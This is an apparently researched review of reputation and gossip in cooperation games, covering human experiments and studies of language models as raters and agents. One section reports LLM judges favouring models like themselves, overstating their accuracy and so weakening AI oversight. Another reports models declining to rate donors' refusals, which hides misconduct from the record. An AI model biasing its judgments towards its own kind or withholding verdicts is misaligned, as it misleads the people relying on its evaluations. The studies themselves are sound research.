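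When agents tended to return the treatment they expected, truthful gossip made no significant difference to cooperation compared with relying only on personal experience. Constant slander lowered cooperation a great deal, and venting lowered it too. The venters' reports were all true, but they spread so much bad news that agents thought worse of each other and cooperated less. Checking each report against the facts would not reveal this distortion. One limitation is that the agents began by cooperating about half the time, so there was plenty of bad news to pass on.

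### What people do when they can misreport

Testori and colleagues summarize a gossip experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which participants had no incentive to lie. Of the messages, 75% were truthful, 7% were false and 18% were unclear.

In *Truth, Lies and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca had 320 people play 20 rounds of a trust game in groups of 16. In each round, an investor sent up to 10 tokens to another participant, called the agent. The agent received three times that amount and decided how much to return. The investor then wrote to the agent's next investor, reporting how many tokens had gone each way. In half of the groups, investors belonged to two teams competing for a bonus, which gave them a reason to lie.

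About 26% of the 3,200 messages were false. When teams competed, investors lied in 43% of messages to the other team and 20% of messages to their own. Without competition, they lied in about 20% of messages to anyone. Recipients seem to have expected competitors to lie more. Without competition, a message that an agent had returned half of the tokens, rather than none, led the next investor to send 5.17 more tokens. Under competition, the same difference increased the amount sent by 3.39 tokens if the message came from a teammate and by 1.71 if it came from a competitor.

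Judging by the rating gap, agents in the competitive groups had less reason to return tokens. They returned 34%, compared with 37% in the other groups, but neither this difference nor the difference in trust was statistically significant.

One explanation is that many of the lies were harmless. Peters and Fonseca distinguish exaggeration, such as making a generous agent sound more generous, from misrepresentation, which makes a trustworthy agent sound untrustworthy or the reverse. Exaggeration still directs trust to the right agents, and without competition the next investor's trust matched the agent's conduct more closely after an exaggeration than after the truth. If the only possible ratings were good and bad, most exaggerations would not be lies. Misrepresentation was the kind of lie that became more common under competition, and participants who explained why they did it said they wanted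 to harm the listener. Misrepresentation also lowered the payoffs of trustworthy agents.

Another explanation is that the agents didn't notice. They never saw the messages, and nobody told them that investors were competing. They were about equally concerned for their reputation in both conditions. In Fonseca and Peters (2018), by contrast, gossip was less effective when everyone knew that messages had a high chance of describing the wrong person. The good result in the trust game may depend on people not realizing how little their reputation was worth.

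#### Competing for reputation

Peters and Fonseca made the writer and the reader of a message compete. In two experiments in Budapest, writers instead had a reason to harm the person they wrote about. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas, sent each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and kept private scores from 0 to 100 for everyone.

*Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020) varied whether participants had a limited budget of points to hand out and whether a high score earned money. Gossip messages mostly matched what the sender had seen. When points were both scarce and worth money, messages about high scorers became more negative, which suggests that participants were trying to lower the leaders' scores. But this was also the only condition in which cooperation rose significantly when gossip began, from 21%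 to 33%, though the gain soon faded.

In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021), each of 234 students had five rivals. A student's pay depended on the gap between their own average score and their rivals', and each point of difference changed it ten times as much under high competition as under low. Students generally sent more negative messages about rivals, but cooperation averaged 44% under high competition and 32% under low. Slander made reputations less reliable, but students also cared more about having a good one, and this effect seems to have been stronger.

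The same experiment tested cross-checking by letting students in some sessions ask for a second message about the same person. This reduced negative messages about rivals when competition was low, but not when it was high. Cooperation averaged 31% with cross-checking and 42% in the control condition. Second messages often contradicted the first, students became more cautious about praising good partners, and average scores fell from 48 to 38. When students could exchange messages in both directions, which was meant to create a bond, cooperation was 40%.

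The students ignored negative messages from people with bad reputations, and criticism did more damage when it came from someone with a good reputation. The players in the 2016 simulations lacked this defence, but it also means a well-regarded liar can do the most harm. In every condition, students who had cooperated more still received more cooperation from others. Cooperation nevertheless declined from 52% when gossip began to 30% in the last round, so fairly informative reputations were not enough to sustain it.

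#### Stars and written reviews

Ratings can also mislead because few people bother to give them. Nesterov (2023), in *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. In one set of sessions, participants could only report truthfully. Most reported when it was free, but few did when it cost them something. Groups could still build cooperation if the reports went into a lasting public record, where even occasional ones accumulated.

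In later sessions, participants could pay to give subjective ratings or, in another condition, to write reviews in their own words. Both led to more cooperation than no reports, and written reviews led to significantly more than ratings alone. This may be partly because reviewers could explain why someone refused, which they couldn't do with a number.

People also seem to lie less than they would if they cared only about money. Samu and colleagues cite dice-rolling experiments in which participants could have earned more by misreporting their rolls but often didn't, partly because they preferred to be honest. The formal models leave out this preference. Some of the resilience in experiments with people may therefore come from the participants' honesty, which agents that care only about their payoffs would lack.

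## How language models rate cooperation and refusal

An LLM agent can give misleading ratings even when it has no reason to lie, because its model may rate refusals by a different rule than other agents expect.

### Extracting a model's rule

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models short stories about a donor and a recipient. Each prompt names the two people and states whether the model previously thought the recipient good or bad and whether the donor helped. The model must then call the donor "good" or "bad". Five phrasings, nine topics (such as a request for money to buy food) and 240 pairs of names give 10,800 prompts for each of the four combinations of act and reputation, or 43,200 in total.

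The table shows how often some of the models gave the donor a good rating. The last two columns give the rating gap for each kind of recipient.

| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Gap, good recipient | Gap, bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.45 |
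| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 25% | 97% | 73% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% | 0.98 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | 0.98 | −0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Nineteen of the 21 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave a good rating every time a donor helped a good recipient. All except Llama 2 7B usually gave a bad rating when the donor refused. When the recipient was bad, 15 models approved of helping at least 95% of the time, but approval of refusing ranged from 1% to 84% across models.

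Phi-3.5 Mini comes closest to image scoring. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o come closest to simple standing, though none is very close. Only Llama 3.3 70B resembles stern judging, and Gemma 2 27B falls between image scoring and shunning.

Pires and colleagues noticed that in most model families, newer and larger models moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Later models don't clearly continue this trend. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player game. Each player may pay into a common pool, which grows before all three share it equally. The prompts called the two choices X and Y so that words like "defect" would not influence the models' judgments. Both models approved of paying in and disapproved of refusing, almost regardless of the other players' reputations,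 which is similar to image scoring.

When the prompt included background on norms that sustain cooperation, the models rated more refusals as justified, mainly when both co-players were bad. The most robust rules in this game also justify a good player's refusal when just one co-player is bad, but the models agreed in only a minority of cases. The three-player setting is more complicated than a single favour, which may be why the models rated players mainly on whether they cooperated.

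### What the ratings reward

Discriminators are stable under public assessment only if c/b lies between the two gaps. With b = 3 and c = 1, six of the 21 models meet this condition, if their average ratings are treated as fixed probabilities and there are no other errors. With b = 5, only DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B meet it.

Under most of the other models' ratings, a donor does best by helping everyone. GPT-4o, for example, excuses 69% of refusals to help bad recipients, but it approves of nearly all help to them. At b = 5, helping a bad recipient brings in 5 × 0.31 ≈ 1.6 at a cost of 1. A model that approves of help to bad recipients gives donors the same incentive as image scoring unless it excuses refusals almost as often.

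Inconsistent verdicts also act like assessment errors. An otherwise perfect observer that made mistakes 10% of the time would show the same gap as GPT-4o for good recipients, 0.80. But GPT-4o's mistakes all favour the donor, so they protect defectors without harming helpers.

Pires and colleagues put the extracted rules into an evolutionary model of 100 players who help everyone, help no one or discriminate by reputation. Players tend to imitate those who earn more, and all of them judge by the rule extracted from the same language model. With public reputations, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and a 1% error rate, donors helped in about 96% of meetings under rules near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. Most of the language models' rules led to help in 50% to 75% of meetings, and Llama 3.3 70B's led to the most.

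Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also supported high cooperation, although neither follows a consistent rule for bad recipients. A possible explanation is that the rating gap for bad recipients is only 0.22 under Grok 2's ratings and −0.08 under Gemini 1.5 Pro's. At b = 5, helping a bad recipient therefore returns about 1.1 for a cost of 1 under Grok 2's ratings, and it slightly reduces the help the donor later receives under Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Donors thus have little or no reason to help defectors.

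The ranking of the models reversed when reputations were private. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero, while models close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, kept a moderate level. The best model for a platform with a shared record may therefore be the worst one when agents keep their own opinions.

### How wording changes the verdict

Changing the names in a story shifted the average ratings by up to almost 10%. Models were more lenient when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman, and ratings also varied with the region the names suggested. The topic had a larger effect. Models were almost 40% less likely to excuse refusing a bad recipient when the prompt described a specific need and spelled out the costs and benefits. Some of the topic's effect is reasonable, since refusing someone money for food is worse than refusing an unspecified favour,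 but the effect of names is harder to defend.

Some models also declined to answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 did so often, especially when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues left these replies out of the averages. In a working reputation system, raters who stayed silent about donors' refusals would hide some of the behaviour that ratings are supposed to discourage.

One extra sentence in the prompt could change a model's rule:

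- Telling Gemini 1.5 Pro that the goal was to maximize cooperation raised its gap for bad recipients from −0.08 to 0.43. This moved it towards image scoring, which supports less cooperation when reputations are public.
- Asking Phi-4 to consider what it would have done in the donor's place raised its approval of refusing bad recipients from 53% to 84%, close to simple standing.
- Asking Llama 3.1 8B to imagine everyone judging as it did cut its approval of helping good recipients from 85% to 2%.

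Two agents that run on the same model may judge by different rules if their owners wrote different prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, barely reacted to any of the instructions.

### Shared judgement and shared mistakes

Under public assessment, agents agree on every rating. Whether agents that use the same model also agree depends on why the model's verdicts vary. Suppose two GPT-4o agents see a donor refuse to help someone they both rate bad. If each independently rates the donor good 69% of the time, they disagree in 43% of cases. If the verdict depends only on the topic and the names, which are the same for both agents, they always agree. Differences in their instructions or memory would then cause some disagreement.

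Agents that agree may also be wrong together. The best measurements come from exams and grading tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about reputations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Mistakes were more similar among models from the same company, and among more accurate models even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model.

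A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

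Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

It is less clear how much mixing model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between providers among the strongest models. However, adding five weaker open models to six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

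Majority voting is a weaker safeguard when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 5% of the time. They share a single verdict in 56% of cases and judge independently in the rest, so their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The majority is then wrong in 0.56 × 5% + 0.44 × 0.7% = 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.7% if they always judged independently. Adding more judges of this kind cannot bring the error rate below 2.8%.

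When agents keep their own opinions, shared mistakes have the advantage of not creating disagreement. Under stern judging with 5% errors, a correlation of 0.56 between two onlookers' errors reduces the share of players they disagree about after five rounds from 33% to 18%. Disagreement still approaches 50% in the long run, so running similar models delays the collapse of stern judging but doesn't prevent it.

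A shared bias against a particular agent is more dangerous than random shared mistakes. If every observer rates an agent lower because of the same feature of its name or style, the agent can't recover by meeting a different observer.

### Models that favour their own kind

A model can also be biased in favour of the agents it rates. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same provider. It marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.84 between the scores a judge gave models and how similar their behaviour was to its own. The correlation changed but persisted after controlling for accuracy.

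LLM judges sometimes appear to favour their own answers because they struggle with hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) compared how often a judge preferred its own bad answer with how often it preferred an equally bad answer from another model. Uncertainty about hard questions accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

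Some models still showed a real bias. On one set of open-ended tasks, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 models showed no bias up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but the bias rose to 12 points at 32 billion.

If a bias of 23 points carried over to reputations, so that a judge excused 23% of refusals by its own kind, the rating gap between helpers and refusers of that kind would fall from 1 to 0.77. Helping would still bring a higher payoff than refusing at b = 3, but defectors of the favoured kind would get more help than other defectors. The effect might be weaker in a plain donation game, where a judge sees only whether the donor helped, than in a game where agents explain themselves in writing.

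### Artificial agents and the punishment dilemma

Players who keep their own opinions may punish each other for justified refusals, a problem theorists call the punishment dilemma. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) studied whether an artificial agent could ease it.

The model has 100 adaptive players, who represent people, and an agent that always discriminates. Players are paired with the agent in a share τ of meetings. The agent can represent one chatbot or many copies with a shared memory, whose judgments never differ. Players judge the agent only by its actions, whatever rule they use for each other. This assumption is based on earlier research suggesting that people judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions.

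Without the agent, there was almost no cooperation under simple standing, stern judging or shunning, and only a modest amount under image scoring. Occasional meetings with the agent raised cooperation substantially under image scoring and simple standing. Under stern judging and shunning, meetings had to be more frequent, but cooperation then jumped to nearly 100%.

The agent rates players partly on how they treat it, and it counts itself as a good recipient, so anyone who refuses it earns a bad rating, whatever the players think of each other. It also meets far more players than any one person could. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, explains that this widens the gap between the reputations of cooperators and defectors, so discriminators can refuse defectors.

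Under stern judging, players' own opinions carry no information at first, so only the agent's ratings can make helping worthwhile. By a rough calculation, this requires τ × b × the agent's rating gap to exceed c. With b = 3 and c = 1, players must meet the agent more than a third of the time, even if it identifies defectors perfectly.

Greater agreement did not always explain higher cooperation. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning. When all players judged the agent by the same rule, stern judging could produce high cooperation even though their opinions of one another remained as divided as before.

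The agent has to discriminate, because one that helped everyone reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and one that refused everyone usually did harm. In *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2024) found a similar pattern with public reputations, where a small share of discriminating agents increased cooperation and unconditional helpers were exploited.

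These results are theoretical, and neither study tested people or language models. The agent influences others by helping and refusing, so nobody has to trust a rating it sends. But if players meet it often enough, they stop discriminating and help everyone, leaving the agent to deal with defectors. In the model, the agent's mistakes are rare and random. If it had a lasting bias against one player, that player would have no reason to help, because the agent would refuse them and everyone else would help them whatever they did.

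## First experiments on reputation among LLM agents

A model that condemns a character in a short story for refusing to help may still refuse when its own payoff is at stake. Two research groups had LLM agents play games for points and gave them a way to track reputations.

### Ten generations of donors

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran a donation game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

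Each population had 12 agents running on the same model. They started with 10 units each and were told to finish with as many as possible. In each of 12 rounds, half of them were donors and could give away any share of their units. The recipient got twice the amount given. Donors and recipients then swapped roles and met new partners.

Before the first round, every agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, which the program repeated to it whenever it was a donor. The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modified those strategies to write their own. The process ran for ten generations.

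Each donor saw a short record of past donations. A donor who met Ana, for example, saw what share of her resources she gave away the last time she was a donor, and that she gave it to Ben. It also saw what Ben had given to Cleo in the round before that, and what Cleo had given one round earlier. The program took these figures from its own log, so they were always true. The agents sent no reports and could not misjudge or lie about an act.

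### Which populations cooperated

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the average number of units agents held at the end. Gifts double and accumulate, so this number grows fast as agents give more. If everyone always gives 20%, the average agent ends with 37 units. At 50% it ends with about 390, at 80% with about 5,400, and at 100% with 30,720.

In a shorter version of the study, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot Claude's runs on a scale that ends at 6,000 units, Gemini's on one that ends at 600 and GPT-4o's on one that ends at 40. The best populations therefore did no better than if every agent had steadily given about 80%, 55% and 20%, respectively. Only Claude's average rose reliably over the generations. Several Gemini populations improved and then crashed, and GPT-4o's declined in all five runs.

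The outcome also depended on how generous a population was at the start. In the two Claude runs where cooperation failed to develop, the first generation gave 44% and 47% on average. In the three successful runs, it gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't develop when initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to locate one, but the idea fits the theory, in which discriminators can't spread until they are common enough to reward each other.

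In a second experiment, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. The table shows the average change in donations per generation in each model's best run of the first experiment, and what happened in the second experiment.

| Model | Change in donations per generation | Meetings with punishment | Final resources when punishment was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
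| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | much lower |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | slightly higher |

Gemini agents punished so often that they impoverished each other. Claude agents hardly ever punished, so if the option to punish helped them at all, it must have worked as a threat. Every agent's instructions did include a warning that others might punish it. But Claude's results varied so much between runs that chance could also explain the apparent benefit.

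Selection may not have caused the rise in Claude's donations. Generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Claude may tend to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a neutral condition, in which agents pass on their instructions without selection. However, its agents trade in a market whose rules they don't know, so the question remains open for the donation game.

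### Did donors excuse justified refusals?

Vallinder and Hughes chose the three-step record because a donor would need at least that much to recognize a justified refusal. If Ana gave Ben little, a donor could check whether Ben had been stingy himself.

The agents did use this information, but apparently not to excuse anyone. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation starts by donating 62% of its resources. After that, its donation rate is 76% of Ana's last rate, plus 19% of Ben's, 5% of Cleo's and 19 percentage points. Suppose Ana gave 30% and Cleo 50%. If Ben had given 60%, Ana now gets about 56% of the donor's resources. If he had given only 10%, she gets about 46%. Under standing, Ana's small gift would be easier to excuse in the second case, but this strategy gives her less.

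The other numerical strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print are similar. They average over the chain or look for generous donors anywhere in it, which is closer to image scoring applied to a neighbourhood than to standing. Shortening the record to Ana's own last donation weakened cooperation among Claude agents and eliminated Gemini's gains. Vallinder and Hughes say the longer record may have helped because it allows more complex norms or because it gives donors more information about how generous the population is. The printed strategies fit the second explanation better, but they are only a small sample.

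Even so, the Claude strategy gives agents a good reason to be generous. For each extra percentage point of her resources that Ana gives, the next donor gives her 0.76 points more, and she receives double what that donor gives. If the two hold equal resources, giving up 1 unit brings back about 1.5 in the next round. If all agents followed this rule, donations would reach its upper limit of 89% within a few rounds.

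A GPT-4o strategy from the tenth generation has the opposite effect. It starts at 6%, raises the gift if anyone in the chain gave more than 50%, lowers it if anyone gave less than 25%, and never gives more than 42%. If all agents followed this rule, none would ever see a gift above 50%, so all would stay at 6%.

### A last round that nobody could foresee

Zhu and colleagues object that Vallinder and Hughes used a finite game, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. But that result applies only when players know which round is the last, and Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be.

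The objection still has some force. The agents had no stated chance of another round either, so it is impossible to calculate whether helping was in their interest. They had to guess, and they probably didn't reason about the end of the game as the theory assumes. The Claude strategy above even includes a plan to give 7 points more in the final 14% of rounds, when a selfish player would stop giving. The agent could never carry out this plan, because it couldn't tell when those rounds had come.

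### RepuNet: choosing partners by reputation

Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents a record of past acts. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents form the reputations themselves. Their system, RepuNet, has no fixed assessment rule. After each meeting, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and adds a score between −1 and 1. It also writes a description of its own reputation.

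The agent then decides whether to keep a link to the partner, which makes future meetings possible. It may also gossip about the partner to another agent. The listener updates its opinion of the partner and can cut its link to them, but it can't link to an agent it has never met.

Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini in three scenarios:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing.
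- In an energy-saving programme, each agent decides whether to accept some discomfort to reduce the community's demand for electricity.
- In an investment game, a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds. If the investor agrees, the money doubles, and the trustee can keep to the agreement or break it.

The table shows how often agents cooperated, joined the programme or completed an investment as agreed, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

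| Version of the system | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Zhu and colleagues criticize the study for including altruists. The longer version, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), shows that ten of the 20 agents had instructions to be altruistic and ten to be self-interested. But altruists alone can't explain the results. Without RepuNet, agents cooperated only 9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, so most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating too. With RepuNet, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time, assuming everyone played equally often. The altruists may still have helped cooperation get started, and no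 condition left them out.

It is less clear how much of this was indirect reciprocity. Without gossip, agents knew only about those they had met, yet cooperation fell by just 2 to 4 points. With 20 agents and lasting links, most of the effect probably came from direct experience and the freedom to choose partners. Some may also have come from the instructions, which made every agent review its own trustworthiness and helpfulness after each meeting.

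Links also make standing less necessary, because an agent can cut its link to a defector instead of refusing to help and risking its own reputation. Ren and colleagues found that cooperators formed dense clusters and left agents with bad reputations isolated. When two agents met, each was instructed to judge the other's trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence. These criteria don't include whether a defection was justified.

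### Tests with newer models

The 2025 version also repeats the prisoner's dilemma with two other models. RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment by Vallinder and Hughes with models from 2026. The closest test, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), mixed six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and a pricing game in which players gain by undercutting each other. The agents were told to maximize their own points. They changed partners every round, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In one version they saw what a partner had done in the last three rounds, and in another they also saw how that partner's own partners had behaved.

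Without any record, the agents achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Records of the partner's actions raised this to 32%, but adding information about earlier partners lowered it to 23%. When the same agents kept meeting each other, they reached 59%. Reputations helped most in the trust game and hardly at all in the pricing game.

More information helped in the earlier study, by Vallinder and Hughes, because donors saw only one of the recipient's own acts and anything further was valuable. In *CoopEval*, donors already saw up to three, and the extra information may mostly have distracted them, which could explain the lower figure for the longer record.

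Tewolde and colleagues prove that standing can sustain full cooperation in these games if agents can trace the whole history. But in the experiments, the LLM agents defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round. They could therefore rarely have been excusing justified refusals, and one defection could set off others, as under image scoring. The agents also don't seem to have been calculating what a good reputation was worth. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, and they cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, which makes a good reputation less valuable.

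Tewolde and colleagues didn't let strategies evolve under reputations, so their test doesn't cover the rise in cooperation that Vallinder and Hughes saw over generations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied cultural evolution with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, but in three games about shared resources and risks. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

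### Gossip without a motive to lie

RepuNet is the only one of these experiments in which agents told each other about third parties. Ren and colleagues anticipated that some gossip might be false, so they had listeners rate each piece on a five-point scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible", considering the gossiper's reputation and how much gossip the listener had doubted before.

The agents had little reason to test this defence. In the prisoner's dilemma, a gossiper does not obviously benefit when a listener avoids someone else. In the investment game, agents sometimes chose partners by reputation, so a trustee might attract more investors by disparaging another trustee. But no prize depended on doing better than others, and no agent had instructions to compete.

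About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, perhaps partly because the instructions described sharing an opinion with a friend as constructive. Ren and colleagues classified these messages by tone, not accuracy, so undeserved praise would count as positive gossip. They blame the collapse of the investment network without RepuNet on "dishonesty", which consisted of broken agreements, not false reports.

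Vallinder and Hughes suggest letting recipients review donors as a next step. In their game, recipients would have a strong motive to lie, because only the richest half survives. Suppose Ana gives Ben 60% of her resources and he reports 30%. A donor following the Claude strategy above would then give Ana about 23 percentage points less of its own resources, and she would lose twice that amount. Ben would lose nothing and improve his chance of finishing ahead of her. Neither study included a reporter who could gain in this way from lying.

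## LLM agents that report on each other in a donation game

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, recipients review donors. Agents learn about strangers only from what other agents write, and nobody can check these messages because only the recipient sees whether the donor helped. The study is therefore the most direct test so far of indirect reciprocity based on unverifiable reports. Zhu and colleagues call their system ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) and consider it robust to untruthful messages. Their results support this for some of the eight models tested, but three others largely stopped cooperating once donors could lie about themselves.

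### Nine agents and 36 meetings

Each run has nine agents that use the same model. In every round two of them meet, one as donor and one as recipient, and each switches roles in its next meeting. If the donor helps, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. No pair meets twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour.

A run lasts 36 rounds, one for each pair of the nine agents. Each agent is the donor in four rounds and the recipient in four, so if all donors help, each agent earns 4 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 16 points.

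Zhu and colleagues tell every agent that it is self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that its only aim is to maximize its own payoff, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. After seeing the donor's choice, the recipient picks a tone (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of under 150 words. The instructions also encourage agents to think about reputation by telling donors that the recipient's message will stay in a log visible to everyone, and telling recipients that it may affect how others treat the donor. In the main experiments, agents also get a short explanation of how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium.

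### When cooperation can be an equilibrium

Zhu and colleagues show that, in equilibrium, self-interested agents refuse everyone if they know which round is the last, or if only the donor and recipient learn of each act. If the game is endless and either acts or gossip are public, cooperation is possible when γ is at least c/b, although universal refusal remains an equilibrium. In the main experiments γ is 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.2.

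The result for endless games without public information is less general than it looks. In the proof, a private refusal never later harms the donor, because other agents can't see it. But a refused agent could respond by refusing its own next recipient, who could do the same, until the chain reaches the agent that started it. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though its members know only their own experience.

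An endless game in which no pair meets twice needs an endless supply of new agents, and among them such a chain of refusals might never get back to the agent who started it, though it could in a small, lasting community. The method is crude because it punishes innocent agents and a single mistake can set it off. Gossip lets agents direct the punishment at whoever refused.

### Does the reporter have a reason to be honest?

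To prove that gossip can support cooperation, Zhu and colleagues describe a strategy for all agents to follow. Donors help an agent until a recipient reports it for defecting, then never help it again. Recipients truthfully report what the donor did.

A donor who always helps then pays 1, receives 5 in its next meeting, pays 1 again, and so on. The present value of this stream is

(γb − c) / (1 − γ²),

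or about 198 at γ = 0.99. A donor who refuses saves 1 now but never gets help again. As long as recipients are honest, donors have a strong reason to help.

Recipients have no comparable reason to be honest. The help an agent gets depends on what others report about it, not on what it reports about others, so its payoff is the same whether its message is true or false. Zhu and colleagues call honest gossip incentive-compatible, which is correct only in the weak sense that a recipient can't gain by lying.

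The reporters in the 2016 simulations by Számadó and colleagues were in the same position, and their honesty disappeared through drift over thousands of generations. In the donation game, even a small benefit from lying, such as a payment from the donor, would give the recipient a strict incentive to lie.

#### Punishing a defector

The proof also has a problem when an agent has to punish. Suppose the log contains a report that Ben defected, and Ana is his next donor. The strategy requires her to refuse. But Ben then truthfully reports that Ana refused him, and every later donor refuses Ana. Refusing saves her 1 but loses her future help worth about 200. She would do better to help Ben, so the threat to punish defectors isn't credible, which is the familiar weakness of image scoring.

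The proof holds if donors follow a standing rule, under which they ignore a complaint from a recipient who was already in bad standing. Ana then keeps her good standing, and the threshold remains γ ≥ c/b. Agents in this system could apply the rule because the log records who wrote each message and when. Recipients would still be indifferent between true and false reports.

Collective punishment, in which everyone refuses to help anyone after the first defection, also makes the threat credible. Zhu and colleagues use it in their proof for the case where all acts are public. With gossip, it would give recipients a reason to lie. If Ana refuses to help Ben and he reports it, he ends all cooperation, including the help he would have received himself. He is better off praising her, and if she expects this, she can refuse him without being punished.

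#### Victims who prefer to keep quiet

Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, found a similar temptation in communities where partners keep meeting. In their model, players choose how much effort to put into each partnership. Both partners benefit when both put in more effort, but shirking also becomes more tempting. Players tell each other about past meetings and can leave things out but can't invent them.

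Their example has three players. If Ann shirks on Bob, he is supposed to tell Carol, and both then shun Ann forever. Once they shun Ann, Bob and Carol have only their own partnership to lose, so they cannot sustain as much effort as before. If Bob keeps quiet, Carol still expects the higher effort and provides it, and he can shirk. He gains by hiding what Ann did whenever the three had been working harder than two partners could sustain alone.

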